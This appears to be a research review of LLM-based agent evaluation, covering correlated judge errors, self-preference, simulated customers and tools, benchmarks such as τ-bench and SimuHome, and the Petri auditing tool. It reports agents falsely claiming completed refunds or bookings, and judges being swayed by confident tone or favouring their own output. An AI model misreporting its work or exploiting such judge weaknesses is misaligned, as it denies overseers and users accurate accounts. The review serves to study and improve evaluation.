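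Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the Hugging Face data. Most of the agreement therefore also appeared between models with no obvious connection. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which makes it harder for a developer to find a judge that is both strong and independent.

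Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, and some gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

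Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to the situation of a real judge. They had 9 judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Separately, they measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

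Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, so it wasn't only because similar models were also better. In one example, the ranking flips as it did for agents A and B. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

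Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They caution that their results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing how capable it is. These figures show that $w$ can stay high when the judge is a different model, but they don't give its value for a simulated shop, because the models were answering exam questions.

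Developers sometimes use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges amount to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, or 51 in total, where independent judges would all fail on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

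In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same Qwen model, with only the random seed changed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average across different models was 0.24. Switching to a different model thus reduces the correlation, but more than half of it remains.

### Whether judges favour their own text

A model might also pass its own mistakes because it prefers its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked models' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise them. When the simulator and judge share a model, the judge reads tool responses and customer messages written by that model, and in some tests the agent's messages too. Studies of self-preference look at how a judge rates its own answers, so they apply most closely when the agent and judge share a model.

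A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with independent "gold" judgments of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the cases where the judge's own answer was objectively wrong. The judges still favoured some of these answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving.

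Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that even this isn't enough to show a bias, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may be guessing when it compares two answers to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that one. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference went beyond this baseline. When they repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries less than those of other models. On general-knowledge questions, however, several of the larger models still showed a clear self-preference.

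Whether the judge prefers its own text or can't work out the right answer makes no difference to the false-pass count, because $m$ is high either way. But the two causes need different remedies. If Roytburg and colleagues are right, having another model write the simulator's text would help little, and so would replacing the judge with a model that has the same knowledge gaps. The developer would need a judge that is better at the task or has the answer.

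Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence that judges have a real preference for their own output. They asked 12 judges whether solutions to programming problems would pass particular tests, and checked the verdicts by running the code. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97 percent, but that average doesn't reveal its bias toward its own solutions. When a solution failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had.

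Strong models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared solutions of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent preference. On a test of instruction-following, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

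### When the deciding fact is missing

The easiest way to measure the effect of evidence is to keep the model fixed and change what it can see. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a coded refund desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and Mohammadi then created 300 faulty versions, each by changing a single step, for example by skipping the eligibility check before a refund. In 200 of these, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run.

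A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of those 200 faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi calls the difference between these two rates *paired discrimination*, and here it was zero. When the same model received the full transcript and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs, a paired discrimination of 1. The instruction contributed to this, because paired discrimination was 0.69 when the model received the full transcript but was asked only about the reply.

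The judge could improve this much without a change of model because the refund desk was code, so the additional steps were an accurate record. In a simulated shop, a careful check of each step could confirm an invented delivery date, and the judge would still need the true date from a source outside the simulation. Asking the judge several times does not replace that source. In Mohammadi's test, a majority vote over three runs of the same judge brought no measurable gain.

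### Failures that judges pass despite the evidence

Judges also pass many failures that they could catch from the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 episodes from τ²-bench, including 1,730 failures. In 616 of these failures, the agent ended by falsely claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on a sample of episodes and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

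The judges seemed to rely on the agent's tone. Confident closing language raised their ratings of task completion by 0.27 to 0.36, regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it was trained on labelled episodes from the same benchmark. The judges' reliance on tone could make a simulator's error more harmful. If the simulated order system confirms a refund that should have failed, the agent will probably report success confidently, and both the false confirmation and the confident tone will then favour a pass.

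A better rubric might help. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a generic rubric and has the judge score episodes whose true outcomes are known. A language model then revises the rubric using the cases the judge got wrong and their correct outcomes. The revision that does best on separate validation episodes becomes the final rubric, which the judge applies to new transcripts without access to the environment.

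On 52 failed episodes from τ-bench, the judge gave 9 false passes with the generic rubric and 6 with the revised one. The paper describes this reduction as "about half", but it is a third, a difference of three episodes. In one of them, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, and the agent told the customer that the booking was successful. The overall difference between the rubrics was not statistically significant ($p = 0.248$). With either rubric, the judge also rejected 8 of the 10 episodes in which the agent had succeeded. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both the agent and the judge, so the experiment can't show whether a different judge would have improved more with the revised rubric.

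The method also needs episodes with reliable labels, which τ-bench gets from its database. A fully simulated shop would need another source of labels. If the developer took them from the simulator, the revised rubric would lead the judge to accept the simulator's mistakes as correct.

### Correcting the reported score

A developer who knows how often a judge is wrong can try to correct the score afterwards. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends this for judges of customer-service transactions, using a method from 1978 called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the judge passes a share $t$ of true successes and a share $f$ of true failures, the estimated true success rate is

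$$\hat{p} = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

where $r$ is the reported rate. In the earlier example, with $m = 0.9$, the judge passes all true successes and 9 percent of agent A's failures. The corrected score for A is (0.636 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.60, which is right.

If the developer uses the same 9 percent for agent B, the corrected score is about 0.68, and B still appears better. But the judge passes 36 percent of B's failures, because the simulator makes more mistakes with B, and using that figure gives the correct score of 0.55. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, against answers known to be true. In a simulated environment, this means finding out what really happened in a sample of each agent's episodes from a source that does not depend on the simulator.

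## Separate judges that inspect recorded state or read the transcript

A judge that can read a database kept by code doesn't have to trust a language model's account of what happened. But many environments have no such database, and some failures wouldn't be recorded in one. How far a developer can trust a separate judge therefore depends on which parts of the environment are code and how much of those parts the judge can see.

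### A rule that compares databases

τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, use a language model for the customer, code for the database and a rule for the judge. At the end of an episode, the rule compares the final database with the one the scenario expects. As Chuang and colleagues describe the two benchmarks, the score also depends on what the agent told the user, but not on the steps it took. An agent that looks up the kettle order twice before it refuses the refund loses nothing.

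The rule checks only the final database and the agent's messages, so the simulated customer's opinion doesn't affect the result. If the agent issues the forbidden 60-dollar refund, it fails even if the customer praises the service, because the database records the refund.

Comparing the final database with the expected one is less useful when the agent should change nothing. In the refund test, the expected database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that explains the policy and an agent that sends one confused message and stops both pass the comparison. Only the check on the agent's messages can distinguish them. A rule can search those messages for a price or an order number, but it is hard to write one that matches a correct explanation of the 30-day policy in any wording.

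The customer can also affect the result indirectly. If the language model playing the customer leaves out the refund request, the database ends in the expected state and the agent passes without being tested on it. In τ²-bench, a "dual-control" environment, the customer can also act on the shared world, which gives the simulator another way to change the state that the rule compares.

### Code for the devices, a model for the explanations

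*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) judges some tasks with code and others with a model. The environment is a simulated smart home with 17 types of device, which follow the industry standard for real ones. The agent receives a request, such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes, and operates the home through tools. Code updates the temperature, light, humidity and air quality every 0.1 seconds of simulated time. The same actions from the same starting point always have the same result.

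The benchmark has 600 episodes in 12 categories of 50. In five categories, the agent has to change something in the home, and code compares the outcome with the goal. If the user asks for a fan speed of 100 percent, the value must match exactly, but if the user complains that the room feels sticky, the humidity only has to fall. For a scheduled action, the code runs the clock forward to the target time and checks the device. It also searches the agent's tool calls for required steps, such as looking up which devices are in the room, so that an agent can't pass by guessing.

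Recorded state adds most to the transcript in scheduling tasks. The scheduling tool confirms that it registered a command but doesn't check whether the command will work, and the agent gets no error message if it later fails. A judge that read only the transcript would see a sensible plan and a confirmation, even though a code check of the recorded state would show that the lights are still on. Agents also had trouble spotting such failures in their own work. When Seo and colleagues prompted an agent to review its schedules, it recovered from at most 18.5 percent of its failures in one scheduling category and from none in another. When the system told it that the commands had failed, it recovered from 55 to 67 percent.

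A language model judges the other seven categories, which contain 350 episodes. In one of them, the agent has to report a value, such as the humidity in the kitchen. The other six contain impossible requests, and the agent has to find the obstacle and explain it. The judge receives the request, the goal and the agent's full reasoning trajectory. For an impossible request, the goal includes the obstacle, for example that the room has no heat pump, so the judge doesn't have to work out whether the request was possible. Code produced the tool responses that the judge relies on.

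Seo and colleagues run this judge three times per episode and take the majority verdict. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.826 with human verdicts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Their results include scores from both kinds of judge. For requests to schedule an action at a set time, code judged the feasible requests and a model judged the impossible ones. GPT-5.1 scored 60 percent on the feasible requests and 100 percent on the impossible ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 50 and 12 percent. An overly lenient model judge would not explain both models' results, but part of any gap between the feasible and impossible scores could still be due to the difference in judges.

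The coded check's results are also open to dispute. On indirect requests such as the one about the sticky room, GPT-4.1 scored 44 percent, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 62 percent. GPT-4.1 had set lights to fade over two or three seconds, but the code measured the brightness immediately. When the check waited three seconds, GPT-4.1 also scored 62 percent. But the prompt had asked for immediate changes, so either score is defensible.

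### A final state that a model infers

Chuang and colleagues still wanted to compare final states, but without building a database. Each scenario $z$ contains the customer's goal and the facts she knows, the system's starting facts $s_0$, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. They wrote 208 scenarios, 157 for training and 51 for testing, and each agent attempts every test scenario ten times.

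A user simulator writes the customer's messages from her goal, her facts, a persona and the agent's earlier messages. The other parts follow these functions, where $h$ is the transcript and $k$ counts the agent's tool calls:

$$r_k = f_{\text{tool}}(s_0, \tilde{s}_{k-1}, q_k)$$

$$\tilde{s}_k = f_{\text{state}}(h_{\le k})$$

$$J_{\text{goal}}(\tilde{s}_{\text{final}}, y_{\text{final}}, h, z) \to \text{completed, user error or agent error}$$

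$$J_{\text{hall}}(h, z) \to \text{tool hallucination (yes/no), user hallucination (yes/no)}$$

The agent sends a query $q_k$ in plain language, such as a request to refund the kettle. The tool simulator writes the response $r_k$ from the starting facts and the current proxy state $\tilde{s}_{k-1}$. The state tracker then rereads the transcript so far and writes a new proxy state, which includes a change only if the tool's response reported success. At the end, the goal judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's last message, $y_{\text{final}}$, with the scenario. It returns "user error" when the simulated customer, rather than the agent, caused the failure. The hallucination judge looks for statements by the tools or the customer that the scenario doesn't support.

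The proxy state depends on the simulator's output, because the tracker infers the state from the tool responses. The next tool response then depends on that state, and the judge scores the result. Suppose the scenario gives the delivery date as 45 days ago and the agent requests the refund anyway. If the tool simulator issues the refund, the proxy state includes it and the agent fails, as it should. If the simulator instead rejects the request, as DreamGym's experience model might, the proxy state matches the expected one, and the hallucination judge has no grounds to flag the rejection, because it fits the scenario's facts. The goal judge also has the transcript, so it might detect that the agent tried to break the policy, but the state comparison would favour a pass.

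Chuang and colleagues use GPT-5 by default for every role except the agent. In this setup, they report that the tools hallucinated in 1.33 percent of episodes and the customer in 0.67 percent. They argue that the evaluation is reliable because the scenarios are complete and human experts agree with the judges.

Their ablations, which weaken one component at a time, support the argument about completeness. Randomly removing more of the system facts made the tool simulators hallucinate more, and removing customer facts had the same effect on the simulated customer. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o only in the tracker raised the tool hallucination rate from 1.33 to 3.61 percent. More demanding personas also raised the customer's hallucination rate, to 1.87 percent for a confused user and 2.75 percent for an ambiguous one.

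A complete scenario gives the judge outside facts, such as the true delivery date, that a judge of a simulated shop would otherwise lack. But people have to write those facts, and they can include only what they expect an agent to ask about. If a benchmark accepts any route to the goal, agents will make queries that nobody foresaw. An agent that takes an unusual route may therefore receive more invented responses than one that takes the obvious route, and their scores will then contain different amounts of error.

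The human checks are less convincing. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. Both agreed with the judge on 94.7 percent for each of the two types of hallucination, but on only 82.7 percent for goal completion, the verdict that produces the score. The advertised figure of more than 90 percent may be the average of these three numbers, 90.7, or it may refer to agreement between the judge and one expert at a time, which can't be lower than agreement among all three.

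Even 94.7 percent agreement between the experts and the judge is little evidence that the judge can detect rare hallucinations. At a rate of 1.33 percent, 50 conversations would contain fewer than one tool hallucination on average, so a judge that never reported any would be right almost every time. The experts and the judge did not agree on 5.3 percent of conversations, four times the hallucination rate. In a separate check of 50 intermediate proxy states, human annotators found 92 percent correct.

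Chuang and colleagues also changed the models used for the roles. The figures below are goal completion rates in percent, and the simulators include the state tracker.

| Agent | GPT-5 in all roles | GPT-5 simulators, Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
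| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

The order of the five agents is the same in every column, which is good evidence that the benchmark can rank them. Chuang and colleagues go further and conclude that the runs rule out circular bias. However, every agent scored lowest in the one configuration where the simulators and the judge came from different companies. This would happen if each judge tended to overlook mistakes that its own model made as a simulator, or if Gemini were a stricter judge and an easier simulator. A run with Gemini simulators and a GPT-5 judge would help decide between these explanations, but none of the three runs used that combination.

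Changing only the judge lowered the scores by 5 to 12 points. If the reported hallucination rates are right, hallucinations could change the outcome of at most 2 percent of episodes, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as how strictly a judge interprets the expected outcome. A developer could use this benchmark to choose between two support agents, but should be careful about reporting that one succeeds 86 percent of the time.

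### An auditor that invents the world

Petri is an open-source tool for finding harmful behaviour in models, such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. Anthropic released it in 2025, and it is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the Red Team of the UK AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. In Petri's terms, the agent under test is the target and the simulator is the auditor.

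The auditor starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor then writes the target's system message, plays the user, defines tools and makes up their results without running any real code. The target sees only the messages and tools the auditor prepared. The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach, and only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch.

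The judge receives the full transcript, with numbered messages, and the dimensions to score. For each dimension, it gives a score from 1 to 10 and a justification that cites particular messages. The programming reference for Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* also lists an optional field for further instructions to the judge, which is empty by default. The documentation doesn't list the seed instruction among the judge's inputs. Withholding it would be sensible, since a judge told which misbehaviour the auditor was looking for might be quicker to find it. The auditor's prompt has a slot for the target model's name, so the simulator can be told which agent it is dealing with.

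Developers choose the auditor and judge models separately, and no rule prevents them from using the same model for both. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends a strong reasoning model as auditor and the strongest available model as judge. Its examples use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from the same company. An optional filter that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor uses the auditor's model unless the developer chooses another.

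In an experiment in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), five models each served as both auditor and judge, so the same model filled both roles in five of the 25 pairings. Each of the 14 targets received 2,775 scores. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did. The researchers also compared scores across auditors, but they describe no similar preference among judges for transcripts in which their own model was the auditor. They averaged the main results over all 25 pairings to limit such biases.

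Invented tool results matter less in an audit than in a test of task completion. The judge assesses how the target behaved given what it saw, and the transcript contains everything it saw, so the judge would find nothing more relevant in a database. If the auditor makes up a delivery date 45 days ago, that date is a premise of the scenario. The target behaves badly if it reads the date and tells the customer that the kettle arrived last week.

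The auditor can still cause the behaviour that the judge attributes to the target. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, early auditors sometimes asked the target whether any authorities should know. Anthropic points out that this turned the test into one of following instructions. Vague seeds added to the problem because the auditor filled the gaps in unrealistic ways. Anthropic later improved many of these seeds by adding concrete background. Missing facts had a similar effect in the PayPal scenarios.

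Returning to earlier points also affects the score. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge reads all branches, not just the final one. Suppose a target misbehaves in 10 percent of attempts and the auditor tries five independent branches. The chance that at least one contains misbehaviour is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

so a persistent auditor can make the same target look much worse. Both Anthropic and Meridian Labs advise developers to compare scores between models and not to interpret them as absolute measurements.

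Petri compensates for some of this by having the judge score the audit as well as the target. The judge separately scores whether the auditor set up a valid scenario, whether the conversation went in circles and whether the setup was realistic. Meridian Labs tells users to check these scores first. A developer can also run a different judge on a stored transcript, without repeating the audit, to measure the effect of the judge alone.

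### A judge that joins the scene

A separate judge can't score behaviour in a situation that never arose. If the simulated customer politely accepts the first refusal, the transcript contains no evidence of what the agent would do under pressure. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having the judge enter the environment as a character and create the situations it needs, which partly recombines the roles of simulator and judge.

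The researchers, from the game company KRAFTON, used a life-simulation game with a family of five. They wrote 32 criteria for good behaviour, such as comforting a distressed relative or fetching a coffee after agreeing to. For each criterion, a language model chooses which family member the judge should play. The judge then inspects the scene with read-only tools, plans a probe and carries it out by talking and acting as any other character can. It can't edit the world or control the other characters, so it has much less power than Petri's auditor.

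Such a judge can easily give away the answer. Suppose the criterion is whether a parent handles a dangerous request responsibly. If the judge, in character, warns the child about a kitchen knife, the parent only has to agree. Ryu and colleagues therefore put a probe gate between the judge's plan and the game. The gate is a separate model call that receives the criterion, the scene, the conversation and the proposed move, and accepts or rejects the move. It rejects moves that contain the desired response, ask the target about a hypothetical case when a live one is possible, or have the judge perform the behaviour under test. The judge may, however, tell the parent that the child is reaching for the knife. After a rejection, the judge gets the reason and can try again, up to six times.

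A further rule excludes the judge's own words and actions from the evidence. The judge must cite at least one event from another character to give a pass or fail, and vague acknowledgements don't support a pass. If the criterion requires action, agreeing to act isn't enough. If the evidence is missing or the judge has prompted the answer, the verdict should be "insufficient".

In the refund test, a judge playing the customer could claim that another employee had promised her an exception. It couldn't mention that the policy requires a refusal, because this would give the agent the answer. If the customer later thanked the agent for the refund, the judge couldn't use her message as evidence that the refund happened and would have to cite the agent's own tool call or reply.

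The researchers compared this judge with two that could only examine recordings of ordinary play. One read the recording in a single pass, and the other could search it. All three judges used GPT-5.4-mini and the same scoring rules. The characters under test either made random choices or used other language-model setups.

| Judge | Reached a pass or fail | Agreed with human labels | Human-labelled failures identified |
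|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording | 56% | 33% | 12 of 144 |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% | 46 of 144 |
| Takes part in the scene | 92% | 70% | 87 of 144 |

Agreement with human labels rose most for conflicts and broken rules, from 17 to 96 percent. Insults and broken promises are rare in ordinary play, so the other judges had little evidence to assess. Even the participating judge agreed with people only 33 percent of the time on memory of earlier events, because the evidence was spread over a long history.

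The participating judge's advantage seems to come mostly from having more evidence. An undecided verdict counts as a disagreement with the human label, even if the situation never occurred in the recording. Dividing agreement by the share of decided cases gives about 76 percent for the participating judge and 74 percent for the one that searches recordings. The comparison is rough because the two judges decided different cases, but it suggests that taking part did not make the judge much better at interpreting the evidence.

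The remaining overlap between the roles carries some risk. In each call, the probing model outputs both its next move in the game and a provisional verdict. If it decides it has enough evidence, it can end the episode and that verdict stands. A separate call scores the episode only if the session runs out of time. The model that created the situation can therefore also decide when to stop looking for evidence. Because one clear failure outweighs any number of successes, the longer the model probes, the more chances the target has to fail.

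Ryu and colleagues call the gate their main defence against leading probes, but they report no run without it, so its effect on the results is unknown. The gate also relies on a language model to decide which probes are leading. They recommend measuring behaviour directly where possible, for example by checking whether a refund exists, and reserving a participating judge for behaviour that appears only in the right situation.

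The table below shows what information each part can access. It omits the agent, which in all of these designs receives only messages and tool or game responses, not the expected outcome.

| Part | Information given in advance | View of the episode | Access to the state of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: simulated customer | Her instructions | Conversation | None |
| τ-bench: scoring rule | Expected outcome | Agent's messages | Final database |
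| SimuHome: coded check | Goal and required steps | Agent's tool calls | Devices and room conditions |
| SimuHome: model judge | Request, goal and any obstacle | Agent's full trajectory | Through tool responses |
| Proxy state: simulated customer | Her goal, facts and persona | Agent's messages | None |
| Proxy state: tool simulators | Starting facts | Agent's current query | Inferred state |
| Proxy state: tracker | Starting facts | Transcript so far | Writes the inferred state |
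| Proxy state: goal judge | Whole scenario | Full transcript | Final inferred state |
| Proxy state: hallucination judge | Whole scenario | Full transcript | Through the transcript |
| Petri: auditor | Seed instruction | All branches | Invents it |
| Petri: judge | Scoring dimensions | All branches | Through the transcript |
| Online judge: character in the scene | Criterion | Recent events and its own notes | Read-only tools |
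| Online judge: probe gate | Criterion | Conversation and proposed move | Description of the scene |
| Online judge: final scorer | Criterion | Episode record, with the judge's acts as context only | Through the record |

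## How the simulator changes the score when another part does the judging

The simulator sets the difficulty of the task before the judge scores the episode. Suppose the customer in the refund test opens by asking for her money back for a kettle. The agent has to find out which order she means, look it up and notice that the delivery was 45 days ago. She might instead open with her order number, the delivery date and an admission that she has missed the 30-day limit. The judge is right to pass an agent that declines the refund in either conversation, but the second tests little more than whether the agent can agree with her.

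This can change which agent looks better. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it obtains the deciding fact and then acts on it correctly. Let $g$ be the probability that it obtains the fact when the customer doesn't volunteer it, $c$ the probability that it then acts correctly, and $v$ the share of episodes in which the customer volunteers it. With a judge that makes no mistakes, the score is

$$R = c\,[\,v + (1 - v)\,g\,]$$

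In an invented example, agent A asks good questions ($g = 0.9$) but is a little careless with the policy ($c = 0.8$), while agent B asks too few questions ($g = 0.6$) but applies the policy well ($c = 0.9$). If the customer never volunteers the fact, A scores 72 percent and B scores 54 percent. If she always does, A scores 80 percent and B scores 90 percent. B moves ahead once $v$, the probability that she volunteers it, exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64. None of these scores includes a false pass, so a better judge wouldn't put A back ahead.

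### Seven simulated customers for one agent

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. Each of seven models played the user once in each of 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. They scored the runs with the benchmarks' own rules, which mostly compare databases.

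With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average reward ranged from 0.644 when GPT-5.4-mini simulated the user to 0.796 when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves this range, since the next-lowest average was 0.720. Each task was run only once, so each average has a standard error of up to about 0.025. The full range is too wide to be chance, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two simulated users could easily be. The reward varied much more on retail tasks, from 0.588 to 0.886, than on banking tasks, where it ranged from 0.412 to 0.458 and the agent failed more than half the tasks with every user.

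Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users followed their instructions, which include a goal, a persona and lists of what the user knows and doesn't know. Under a general guideline, the user should also reveal information gradually and wait for the agent to ask. Claude Opus 4.8 turned the instructions for each task into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, and a different model checked the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded each conversation without knowing which model had played the user.

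A simulated user counts as faithful in an episode only if it meets every criterion. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so even a user that met each one 97 percent of the time, independently, would be faithful in only about 84 percent of episodes ($0.97^{5.7} \approx 0.84$). The best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, reached 86 percent. Price was a poor predictor of faithfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 18 cents per episode and was faithful in 78 percent of episodes, while Gemma-31B cost less than 2 cents and was faithful in 85 percent.

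The user breached her instructions at least once in 24.4 percent of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. The effect on the reward depended on the type of breach. In 134 cases the user strayed from her goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome that her instructions ruled out. In those episodes the agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. Early disclosure was more common, with 480 cases, but the pass rate was only 4.3 points lower on average, and it was higher in at least half of the comparisons.

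However, the agent did less work for the same reward. In successful episodes with early disclosure, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. For example, one telecom customer gave her name and phone number in her first message, before the agent had asked for either. Jain and Sandhu don't say they matched episodes by task, so some of the difference might come from tasks that need fewer steps anyway.

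The formula above suggests why early disclosure barely affected the reward. GPT-5.5 can easily ask for a name and a phone number, so $g$ was probably close to 1 for the facts these users gave away. The effect could be much larger with a weaker agent or with facts that are harder to discover. The reward is also a poor way to find a faithful user. On telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful in 47 percent of episodes and GPT-4.1-mini in 74 percent.

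The main limitation, which Jain and Sandhu acknowledge, is that one model wrote and applied the grading criteria. If Claude Opus 4.8 misreads an instruction, it can write a mistaken criterion and then apply it consistently. The human check was small. One author read ten tasks in full and another 50 criteria and verdicts.

A check without a language model suggests that the grader missed some breaches. Some telecom tasks require the customer to change a setting on her phone. In 54 of 658 episodes she never made a required change, yet she passed every criterion in 23 of those. Some of these passes may be correct, because the agent may never have asked for the change. If the others are grading errors, more than 24.4 percent of the successes contained a breach.

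### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures how realistically simulated users behave. Its researchers recruited 451 people in three independent groups, each covering the same 165 τ-bench tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on those tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

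They combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how the user gives information ($D_2$), how she asks for and expresses clarity ($D_3$) and how she reacts to errors ($D_4$). Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If a count is $M$ for the simulated user and $H$ for people, the similarity is

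$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages were very short, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The full index is

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + 100(1 - \text{MAE})\right]$$

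where ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, calculated over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average difference between a model's ratings of the agent and people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.9 when compared with other people. The total weights all six parts equally, so it doesn't show whether a difference affects the agent's performance. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost the most points on communication style, where it scored 45.1, but it scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors. An agent may do equally well with a polite customer and a curt one, but a customer who won't repeat her order number makes the task harder.

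GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human users. It completed more with most general-purpose models simulating the user, up to 77.8 percent. In one retail task, GPT-4o as the customer answered in full sentences with all the relevant details and finished in three turns. A person with the same instructions answered in fragments and took eight. When the agent made a mistake, simulated users also tended to propose an alternative, while people were more likely to complain or repeat that it was wrong.

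The comparison with real customers may be too favourable to the simulators, because the human conversations were filtered. GPT-5 scored every participant on how well they had followed the instructions and completed the survey, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. This filter would probably have removed anyone who ignored half the task or invented an account number. One researcher also labelled 51 conversations. The filter rejected 6 of the 40 labelled good and accepted 2 of the 11 labelled bad. Participants could also see some of the agent's intermediate steps, which a simulated τ-bench customer can't.

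### Letting the customer grade the agent

Some developers have the simulated user rate the agent at the end of the conversation. In the Sim2Real study, both the human participants and the models completed a survey about the agent after each task. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more generously than people did. Its scores were 1.11 points higher for how human-like the agent was, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, scoring it 0.15 points lower.

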